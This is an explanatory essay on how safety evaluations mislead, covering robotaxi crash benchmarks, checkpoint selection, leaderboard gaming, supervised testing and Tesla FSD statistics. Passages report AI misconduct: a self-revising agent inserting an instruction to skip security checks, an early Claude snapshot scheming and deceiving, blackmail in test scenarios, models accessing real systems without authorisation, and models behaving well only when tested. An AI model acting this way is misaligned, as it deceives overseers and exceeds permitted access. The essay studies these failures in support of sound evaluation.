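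Waymo weights the human crash benchmark by where its cars drive. Suppose people have 8 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles in the centre. Their average is 3.2. If Waymo's cars drive three-fifths of their miles in the centre, the fair benchmark for them is 5.6.

Waymo also filters its own crashes to match the police data. It leaves out crashes where nothing touched its car or where its car was legally parked. Police records omit the same kinds of crashes for human drivers, so the comparison is fair. But if a Waymo car stops suddenly and two other cars collide as they swerve around it, that crash doesn't count against Waymo.

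Much of this method has passed peer review, for example in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used a human rate of 2.80 for the first 7.1 million miles, when Waymo's rate was 0.41. The human benchmark has since risen to 3.77 as the method and the list of cities have changed, which does not mean that people have become worse drivers.

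### Time of day

The public figures are not adjusted for time of day, since the mileage data behind them are yearly averages. This matters for a taxi company like Waymo, because overnight driving makes up 1.5% of human mileage but four times that share of Waymo's.

In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used hourly traffic data from the company Inrix to fill the gap. Between midnight and 4 a.m., people crashed at 2 to 4.8 times the average rate on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on the county and the severity of the crash. People driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Compared with this group, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles (confidence interval 77% to 88%).

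The percentage happens to equal the one for 271.3 million miles, but the two figures cover different periods and cities, so the match does not show that time of day makes no difference. Adjusting for time of day would favor the fleet, because comparing a night-time taxi fleet with people who mostly drive by day holds the fleet to a stricter standard than its conditions justify.

### Results from city to city

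The table gives Waymo's injury crashes per million miles through June 2026. The last column compares every city with the Phoenix benchmark, which is the lowest. It shows how much each percentage depends on the choice of benchmark, though drivers in Phoenix are not a fair comparison group for cars in San Francisco.

| Area | Waymo | Local human benchmark | Waymo against local benchmark | Waymo against Phoenix benchmark |
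|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 66% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 56% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 73% lower |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower | 58% lower |

Waymo's cars crash more often per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their reduction relative to the human benchmark is bigger in San Francisco because the benchmark there is more than three times as high. Similarly, Atlanta has the second-highest Waymo crash rate and the second-largest reduction. The reductions measure how much the cars improve on local drivers, so a passenger who wants to know where a mile in one is least likely to end in an injury crash needs the crash rates instead.

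### The insurers' study

Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human side. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, instead left the human records alone and removed driverless incidents that an ordinary person would never have reported (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

The three researchers started with 1,692 federal records of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 because the automation was off, the incident did not happen on a public road, or it was not really a crash, and two more because the descriptions were too incomplete. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the description whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or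 maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates (0.25 to 0.40) is well below 1.

The judgement about each crash is subjective, so the researchers checked whether the federal record mentioned any police involvement. It did for 68% of the incidents they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. They take this as a sign that their count was cautious. But those percentages add up to about 180 incidents, more than the 159 they counted, so it is not obvious that the count was cautious. Police may also take more interest in a driverless car than in an ordinary one. If Waymo's rate were raised by the ratio of 180 to 159, it would still be 64% below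 the human rate.

The study excludes freeways from both the human crash count and the human mileage. This was necessary because Waymo's cars did not carry passengers on freeways without a driver in those years, and 22% of the human crashes happened there. Removing the freeway crashes but keeping the freeway miles would have made people look safer than they are.

The two sources' results for injury crashes are close overall but differ for individual cities. The table's IIHS injury figures come from the study's own counts and mileage and are based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

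| Area | IIHS, all reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 75% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 78% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher | No Waymo crashes | 84% lower |
| All areas | 68% lower | 81% lower | 82% lower |

The Austin result is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, too few to support any conclusion. The IIHS press release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rounds the Austin figure to 4%. San Francisco needs more explanation because it has the smallest reduction in one source and the largest in the other.

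The human injury rate is about 1.3 in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's data, a difference much larger than the 47% Waymo adds for unreported crashes. Geography is one reason for the difference. Waymo's cars drove roughly within the city of San Francisco during the study, but the human data cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own benchmark gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

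Police records probably account for some of the gap too. In the San Francisco area, more than half of the recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is more likely because fewer minor crashes get into the records around San Francisco than because drivers there are so much worse at avoiding injury once they crash. The missing crashes would make the human rate too low and the 35% an underestimate. In Phoenix the bias may run the other way, because Arizona's reporting threshold was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California, which brought more small human crashes into the count.

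Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for time of day. In their study, 41% of the Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. That is consistent with a fleet that operates late, and it suggests that a benchmark matched by time of day would have been higher. But almost half of the Waymo crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. If the cars spend much of their time on slow streets, a fair benchmark for serious crashes might be lower. The researchers could not check either point because nobody publishes mileage by lighting or speed limit for both groups.

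The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, since they handle unreported crashes in opposite ways, but they are not fully independent because both use crash reports from the companies and mileage from Waymo. Their results also provide no evidence about other companies. The IIHS study found 50 reportable crashes by Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless service in 2023, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise had not released its mileage. Researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that volunteer their mileage, and a company with a poor record has less reason to do so.

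*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports. Its results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, which make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But the method cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often, for the same reason that shares of deaths misled people about the Apollo astronauts. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymo's cars have 48% fewer of them per mile. Their share is large because Waymo's cars have an even greater reduction in other kinds of crash relative to the benchmark.

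### Average drivers and sober ones

The usual objection to all of these benchmarks is that the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a car that beats it is not necessarily as safe as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues accept this point. They consider it legitimate to compare the cars both with how people actually drive and with how well a person could drive, but they make only the first comparison in their study.

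Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the status quo, as researchers do with technologies such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that the data for a stricter test don't exist. Police records show which drivers in crashes were drunk, but calculating a crash rate for sober drivers also requires the number of miles people drive sober, which nobody collects locally. Waymo does compare its software in simulations with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but it cannot turn this comparison into a crash rate.

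The reply works well for a city that expects driverless taxis to replace a cross-section of its traffic. It is weaker if they mostly replace certain kinds of drivers, which matters for the night-time results. Waymo calculates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had in the same places at the same times. More than half of that difference, 189 crashes, came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when more of the human drivers are tired or drunk. The high night-time benchmark is right if a Waymo ride at 2 a.m. replaces a drunk person's drive home, but too lenient if it replaces a ride with a sober taxi driver on the same dark streets.

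Waymo's advantage is large enough to withstand a much stricter benchmark. If sober, attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo would still have 64% fewer than they do. Its advantage would disappear only if their rate were 82% below average. In insurance data covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall. It had 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, a somewhat stricter benchmark because these cars have better safety equipment. This suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the difference, but the newer-car group can still include drunk drivers.

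How to treat empty cars also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A human-driven car always has somebody in it who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty when they crashed. Six of those 31 crashes were recorded as worse than property damage, compared with 15 of the 33 involving occupied cars. This difference is a real benefit to a city counting injuries, unless the empty trips add a lot of traffic, but it biases an engineer's estimate of how well the car drives. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the drop in injury crashes.

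None of these benchmarks can yet be used to compare deaths. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none is very weak evidence that its rate is lower.

A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human-driven taxi needs to know the taxi's crash rate, but Waymo says that no public source has both the crashes and the mileage of taxi or ride-hailing drivers for a wide range of outcomes. In 2023, Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a benchmark from private records of ride-hailing drivers, but such data are hard to obtain and often cover only one place and period. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require driverless car companies to report their mileage by month and location. The same rule for ride-hailing companies with human drivers would make the passenger's comparison possible.

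## When the system was chosen because it passed

Even a fair comparison group cannot correct for a system having passed its test by chance or because it was trained to pass. Developers save many checkpoints while training a model, test them, and release one that did well. If they tested enough checkpoints, a bad one may have passed by chance. If they also used the results to guide training, the model may have learned to handle the test's cases and little else.

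### Twenty checkpoints and one lucky pass

Suppose a developer has twenty checkpoints, each of which does something harmful in 5% of trials. The developer will release a checkpoint only if it fails at most once in 100 trials. A given checkpoint has a 0.95^100, or 0.6%, chance of no failures and a 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99, or 3.1%, chance of exactly one. Each checkpoint therefore has a 3.7% chance of passing, so a developer who tested only one would almost always discover the problem.

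With twenty independent checkpoints, the chance that none passes is 0.963^20, or 47%, so at least one passes 53% of the time. The developer can then truthfully report that the released model failed at most once in 100 trials. But its real failure rate is still 5%, so we should again expect regression to the mean, with about five failures in a fresh test of 100 trials.

| Independent checkpoints tried | Chance that at least one passes |
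|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 85% |

Real checkpoints are rarely independent. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run share almost all their training, and developers usually test them on the same tasks, so they tend to fail on the same tasks. If all twenty behaved identically, the chance that at least one would pass would be 3.7%, the same as for a single checkpoint. If they came from five separate runs, with four identical checkpoints from each, it would be 17%. Correlation makes a lucky pass rarer, but a model that passed by luck would still fail about five times in 100 on fresh tasks.

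Picking the best scorer also finds models that really are better, if there are any. Suppose one of the twenty checkpoints fails in 1% of trials and the other nineteen fail in 5%. The better one passes 74% of the time, while the others produce 0.7 passes between them on average, so about half of the passes come from the better one.

A longer test makes it less likely that a system passes by luck. If the developer kept the 1% limit but ran 1,000 trials, allowing at most 10 failures, the chance that any of twenty checkpoints with a 5% failure rate would pass is less than one in a billion. More data helps here because the error comes from chance, whereas it could not correct the comparison between healthy workers and the general population.

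### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual Elo scale, also used in chess, a lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

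*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses data collected from the site between January and March 2025. Besides Meta's 27 private variants, it reports 16 more on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images, and 10 private models from Google, but none from academic labs. Picking the top score also selects for good luck, so a ranking that compares one company's best of 27 with another's only entry favours the company with 27.

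The researchers tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

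LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer may test private variants, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also rejected the paper's simulated gains, because their size depends on how much variation between models the researchers assumed. The paper is inconsistent about these gains, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena itself estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one.

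LMArena is right that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap between them is unremarkable. But a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from this noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. LMArena's lower figure is plausible for variants that each received more votes.

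New votes remove the error only gradually if the operator adds them to the old ones. A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high, on average, after another 2,000. The operator could remove the error at once by leaving out the votes used to choose which variant to publish.

LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the site would mark a model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), applies a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release, until it has "enough" fresh votes. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every variant's score and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time per developer. Publishing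 the scores would be more useful to readers, because they could see how many variants a developer tried to get a top score.

Fresh votes also cannot remove an advantage from training on the kind of question Arena's users ask. Private variants help a company collect such questions. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The researchers then trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the proportion of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not measure Arena scores. It is still a good example of how training can raise a test score much more than it raises ability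 elsewhere.

### When test results guide training

Suppose a sound model behaves well in general, while a brittle one behaves well only on cases like those in the test. Of 200 models, 100 are sound and 100 are brittle. If 95% of the sound models pass but only 10% of the brittle ones do, 95 of the 105 models that pass are sound. A model that passes is therefore about 90% likely to be sound.

Now suppose the developers train on the test's cases, which raises the brittle models' pass rate to 80%. Then 175 models pass, of which still only 95 are sound, so a model that passes is 54% likely to be sound. It was 50% likely before the test, so passing is almost no evidence of soundness.

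Both results follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of sound models ÷ pass rate of brittle models)

A pass multiplies the odds that a model is not brittle by 9.5 when brittle models rarely pass, and by about 1.2 when they usually do. A longer test would not help in the second situation, because brittle models pass when their training has covered this kind of test case, and that training would also cover a thousand more of the same kind.

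Training on the test may also make some models sound, which is presumably why the developers do it. If it made 60 of the brittle models sound, there would be 160 sound models and 40 brittle ones, and 83% of the models that passed would be sound. But 80% of all the models would be sound before the test, so passing is very little additional evidence that a model is sound. The developers need other evidence that the training worked.

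A held-out test, whose results played no part in training or choosing the system, can provide further evidence that a model is sound. Suppose the 175 passing models from the earlier case take one, and 95% of the sound models and 10% of the brittle ones pass. About 90 sound models and 8 brittle ones would pass, so a model that passed both tests would be 92% likely to be sound. But if developers adjust a failing model until it passes, the test has begun to guide training, and the brittle models' pass rate will start to rise.

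The same thing can happen when software does the selecting. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent revises both another agent and its own method of revising. Some benchmark tasks used self-signed certificates, which a program should normally refuse because no trusted authority has vouched for them. In response, the revising agent added a permanent instruction to skip the security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless held-out tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A separate test matters even more for such a system because it can try far more versions than a human team.

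### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests run on it. In 2025, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticised the alignment tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which were meant to detect deception and other unwanted behaviour. Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to improve it. Nostalgebraist inferred an unstated stopping rule, which was to continue until a snapshot did well on enough of the tests and then release that snapshot.

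A procedure like this guarantees that the released model passes, whether or not it is sound. The model might have passed by luck, while others trained the same way often fail similar tests. It might have learned the tested cases as exceptions and still behave badly elsewhere. It might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Apollo did not test the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic believed that this version would have done better, but nostalgebraist was not reassured, because Anthropic had kept adjusting the model until it looked aligned on the company's own tests.

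Nostalgebraist wanted Anthropic to hold some tests back for the final checkpoint and to have outsiders test that checkpoint too. The criticism also acknowledged that when a final test goes badly, the developer will presumably try to fix the model, which makes the test part of development from then on. Tests whose results are rarely used to change the model would still be better than tests whose results are used that way all the time.

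Two of the card's co-authors replied. One said that the alignment assessment was never meant to be a safety case, a full argument that the model is safe to release. The main argument for releasing Claude Opus 4 was that it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. The co-author also said that for most of the assessment, staff and automated tools searched for inputs that would make the model misbehave, changing their approach as they went, rather than using a fixed set of questions. Anthropic had not tried to train away everything it found. Some training aimed to improve the model's behavior in general, but the team did not target its tendency to blackmail people in certain test scenarios, because they did not understand the cause and considered training on similar examples too narrow a fix.

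These are good answers to part of the criticism. A brittle model is less likely to pass tests that keep changing, and a result on blackmail is more informative if nobody trained the model on blackmail tests. But the same co-author conceded that changing the tests does not remove the problem, because a developer could keep adjusting a model until its best testers found nothing, and the model might still misbehave in ways they had not thought of. The co-author did not think that Anthropic had done very much of this for Claude 4.

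The other co-author described a different stopping rule, under which the team continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. If a test had contributed a lot to training, the team gave more weight to others. But the separation wasn't strict, because the team didn't deliberately ignore any tests until the end. The co-author thought the team had done enough to avoid serious concern. Early snapshots and older models also provided some evidence, since a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development.

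Giving more weight to less-used tests is a weaker form of holding a test out. Its value depends on how little those tests influenced the model, and outsiders have to take that on trust. The co-author accepted that a report relying much less on trust would need to be a few times longer. Repeating Apollo's tests on the released model would have been a simpler check and would have shown whether the later training had fixed the problem Apollo found.

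### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic's documents from 2026 contain some checks of this kind, though they serve different purposes. A correction to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card concerns answers to leaked benchmark problems. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, and 8 of 11 answers were still correct. The rerun separated what the model could work out from what it could look up, but its purpose was to correct one score, not to test whether the model should be released. Anthropic also ran safety tests on multiple snapshots of Opus 4.6 and on the final release candidate. Testing the final candidate closes one of the gaps in the Claude 4 case, at least for the tests Anthropic ran on it. An assessor would also want to know how many snapshots there were.

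Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) put the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It treats contamination of the tests, or "Goodharting", as a separate risk to assess. The term comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The company also checks its training exercises for flaws that a model could exploit. These checks found many problems, but some only after the model had trained on the exercises, and Anthropic had not measured how effective the checks were.

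Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic had believed were cut off from the internet. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. A held-out test based on the same ideas would probably have missed the problem too, because holding tests back helps detect whether a model has learned particular cases, not how it behaves in a kind of case that nobody wrote.

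Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks. It also built a new held-out test for biased reasoning, a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. Two of its newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had the lowest rates. Adding more alignment exercises to training also lowered the rate on this test, which is better evidence than improvement on the exercises themselves. But Anthropic designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so the test measures a known failure. If Anthropic now uses this test to choose training exercises, it will need a different one to judge the next model.

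Anthropic also changed its overall judgement after the incidents, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It said the incidents had made it less certain.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who receives a passing result needs four things from the developer.

1. **The number of versions tried.** This includes abandoned training runs and private variants, with some indication of how similar they were. An assessor can then estimate how likely a lucky pass was, as in the table of checkpoints above.
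2. **The stopping rule, and the date when the developer wrote it down.** A developer who decides in advance to test five checkpoints and report all five results gives much better evidence than one who stops at the first pass.
3. **A list of the tests that fed back into training.** Copying test questions into the training data is the obvious way for this to happen, but a test also feeds back if staff read the results and change the training to improve them. Tests that only helped to choose between checkpoints belong on the list too, with a separate label.
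4. **One held-out test, used once.** The developer should run it on the exact version it intends to release and publish the result whatever it is. It is better if outsiders write the test and keep it, so that nobody has to trust the developer not to look.

The held-out test also needs enough trials to rule out a failure rate that matters. If a model gets through 100 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. If the model fails and the developer changes it, the next version needs a new held-out test.

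## When a person supervised the test

Even a held-out test with many trials can give the wrong failure rate if someone stepped in before things went wrong. When a safety driver brakes, or a programmer refuses to let an AI agent delete a folder, nobody finds out what the system would have done alone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because a person's decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives some standard examples. A court learns whether a defendant will misbehave before trial only if a judge grants bail, and a bank learns whether a borrower will repay only if it makes the loan.

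A supervised result fairly measures how the system and its supervisor perform together. If the supervisor is going to stay, that is what a buyer needs to know. But the same result can be a badly wrong estimate of what the system would do alone.

### What blocked actions can hide

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions. A reviewer blocks 100 and approves the other 900, of which 9 prove harmful. The recorded harm rate is 9 in 900, or 1%.

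If all the blocked actions were harmless, the agent would have done harm 9 times in 1,000 without the reviewer, a rate of 0.9%. If all of them were harmful, it would have done harm 109 times, a rate of 10.9%. These are worst-case bounds, which hold whatever the missing outcomes are:

lowest possible rate = harmful approved actions ÷ all proposed actions

highest possible rate = (harmful approved actions + blocked actions) ÷ all proposed actions

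The gap between the bounds always equals the share of actions that the reviewer blocked, which is 10 percentage points here. Testing 100,000 actions in the same proportions would not narrow it. A mild assumption raises the lower bound slightly. If the reviewer is no worse than chance at spotting harm, the blocked actions are harmful at least as often as the approved ones, so the rate without review is at least 1%. This doesn't change the upper bound, which matters more for safety.

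The better remedy is to find some of the missing outcomes. Suppose an auditor picks 50 of the blocked actions at random, runs each in an isolated copy of the computer system, and finds that 30 would have done harm. That suggests about 60 of the 100 blocked actions would have done harm. Adding the 9 harmful actions that got through gives 69 in 1,000, or 6.9%, almost seven times the recorded rate. Because the auditor tested only half of the blocked actions, this estimate has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

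The auditor has to choose the actions at random. If the reviewer had passed on the 50 most alarming ones, nobody could assume that the other 50 were similar. The audit would then show only that at least 39 actions were harmful and that 50 were unknown, so the rate would be between 3.9% and 8.9%.

It also helps to mix in some approved actions without telling the assessors which are which. This keeps the reviewer's opinion from influencing theirs and may reveal harm that nobody noticed at the time. But even a careful audit covers only the actions the agent proposed under review. An agent that has just deleted the wrong folder may then do something it would have had no reason to propose if the reviewer had stopped the deletion.

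### Strict and lenient judges

When nobody can rerun the blocked cases, differences between supervisors can provide some of the missing information. Suppose two reviewers each get 1,000 actions from the same agent, assigned at random. The strict one approves 850, of which 5 are harmful. The lenient one approves 950, of which 30 are harmful. From the strict reviewer's record alone, the harm rate without review could be anything from 0.5% to 15.5%. The lenient reviewer's record narrows this to between 3% and 8%. Because the actions were assigned at random, the narrower range applies to both sets, apart from sampling error.

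The two records also give a rate of harm for the borderline cases. The lenient reviewer let through 100 more actions and 25 more harms than the strict one, so about a quarter of the extra actions were harmful. This calculation further assumes that the lenient reviewer would have approved everything the strict one did.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used the same idea to compare an algorithm with human judges. The method starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, because all their outcomes are known. The algorithm then "jails" those it rates riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. If the remaining defendants commit less misconduct than those the stricter judge released, the algorithm has done better at the same release rate. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied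 this approach to bail decisions in New York City.

The method requires courts to assign cases to judges more or less at random, at least among similar cases at the same court and time. Otherwise the lenient judge may have had easier defendants. It also assumes that a defendant behaves the same way whichever judge grants release. The lenient judge has already detained some people, perhaps because of something in the courtroom that was not recorded. This can make the algorithm look better than it is, because it might have released some of those people. The error is smaller when the algorithm and the judge rank the same defendants as most dangerous.

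A company testing an AI agent could create these conditions deliberately by randomly assigning actions to reviewers with stricter or looser instructions. But it would still have no outcomes for actions that even the most lenient reviewer blocked, and those are probably the most dangerous ones.

### Bounds that depend on an assumption

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful, while a single estimate usually requires assuming that the hidden cases resemble the observed ones. Researchers have recently looked for something in between. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, limits how much the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases that look alike in the records. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) If half of the observed cases end badly and the limit is a factor of 2, between a third and two-thirds of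 similar hidden cases could end badly.

The analyst has to choose the limit, and that choice can determine the result. In the example with 1,000 actions, the odds of harm among approved actions are 1 to 99. A limit of 10 would put the harm rate at no more than 9.2% among blocked actions and 1.8% overall, but the audit found an overall rate of 6.9%. The true odds among blocked actions were about 150 times those among approved ones, because the reviewer was good at spotting harmful actions. A smaller limit might be enough if the records described each action well, because the analyst could then compare similar actions. But the better the supervisor is at catching things the records don't mention, the more the blocked actions can differ from the approved ones.

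Mansouri studies the average of the largest errors, such as the worst 5%, rather than the average of all errors. Supervision can hide many of these large errors and can even make it impossible to tell which of two systems is better. In one of the paper's examples, only a quarter of the cases have labels, half of them 0 and half 1. A system that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1 do equally well on these cases, but either could be far better overall, depending on whether the hidden labels are all 0 or all 1. Collecting more data of the same kind would not show which system is better.

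The paper also gives a rule for choosing which hidden outcomes to recover first. The best candidates are those that are very uncertain, would make a large difference to the measured loss, and take little effort to check. In an experiment on loans, Mansouri concealed known repayment outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Choosing by this rule removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, whereas choosing at random removed 16%. For an AI agent, this would mean checking a blocked attempt to change a customer database before a blocked attempt to rename a draft. However, an auditor can't scale up the results of such a targeted check, as they could with the 50 random actions, without correcting for how likely each case was to be chosen.

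Wide bounds can also be enough for a decision. Liu and colleagues study the accuracy and fairness of algorithms applied to two groups of people. Without assuming anything about why labels are missing, they can sometimes show that an existing algorithm is not the best available, and construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels turn out to be. They get a single estimate only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded attributes, missing outcomes are like observed ones. That assumption would rarely hold when a driver grabs the wheel because a child is about to run into the road.

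### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the company's figures for North America in the twelve months to October 2026. Cars using FSD travelled 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, defined as those in which an airbag or another restraint deployed.

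| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Tesla from before 2014 driven manually, without them | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

Cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) go nine times as far between major collisions as the estimated US average, and three times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features, which include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.

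Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had taken over by then. This rule sensibly covers takeovers that come too late, but a successful takeover leaves no collision to count. The 6 million miles therefore reflect the performance of FSD together with a driver who may have prevented any number of collisions.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping* puts the average distance between interventions at around 25 miles. At that rate, drivers would take over about 240,000 times for each recorded major collision. Most of these takeovers are probably for missed turns or annoying lane choices. But if just one in 120,000 prevented a major collision, FSD alone would have major collisions about as often as people driving Teslas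 manually. If one in 10,000 did, it would have one every 240,000 miles, almost three times as often as the US average. The 25-mile figure does not come from Tesla and may be quite inaccurate, and nobody outside the company knows what share of takeovers prevent a crash. The collision data therefore can't show whether the software alone is much safer or much more dangerous than a person.

### FSD on and FSD off

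Whether a supervised driver is safer with FSD on is a separate question, which collision data can help answer. Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the "most direct and statistically valid" one, because all the cars belong to one fleet and report through the same system. It is better than a comparison with the US average, which includes many old cars.

Tesla gives more detail in *Article 39*, a dossier that seeks exemptions from European rules. In North America in 2025, cars using FSD had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, 50% fewer on busier town roads and 40% fewer on local access roads. Tesla is right to separate the types of road, because highways have fewer collisions per mile and accounted for 63% of FSD miles, compared with 46% of manual miles.

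Tesla also acknowledges in the dossier that these comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and any of these factors could affect that choice. Tesla therefore describes the results as observational associations, not estimates of FSD's causal effect.

Drivers' choice of when to use FSD could by itself produce a large difference in collision rates. Suppose cars have one collision per million easy miles and four per million hard miles, with or without FSD. If 90% of FSD miles are easy but only half of manual miles are, FSD cars will have 1.3 collisions per million miles and manual cars 2.5. FSD would then seem to nearly halve the risk even though it had no effect on it.

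Figures from Australia and New Zealand have the same weakness. According to techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km*, Teslas there had one collision per 1.78 million kilometres with FSD and one per 1.07 million when driven manually, which is 40% fewer collisions per kilometre with FSD. techAU also reports that the insurer Zurich now offers cheaper premiums to drivers who use FSD, and takes this as confirmation that the software makes driving safer. But Zurich, like the life insurer with the astronauts, only needs to know who will crash less. If careful people are more likely to use FSD, the discount makes sense even if the software has no effect.

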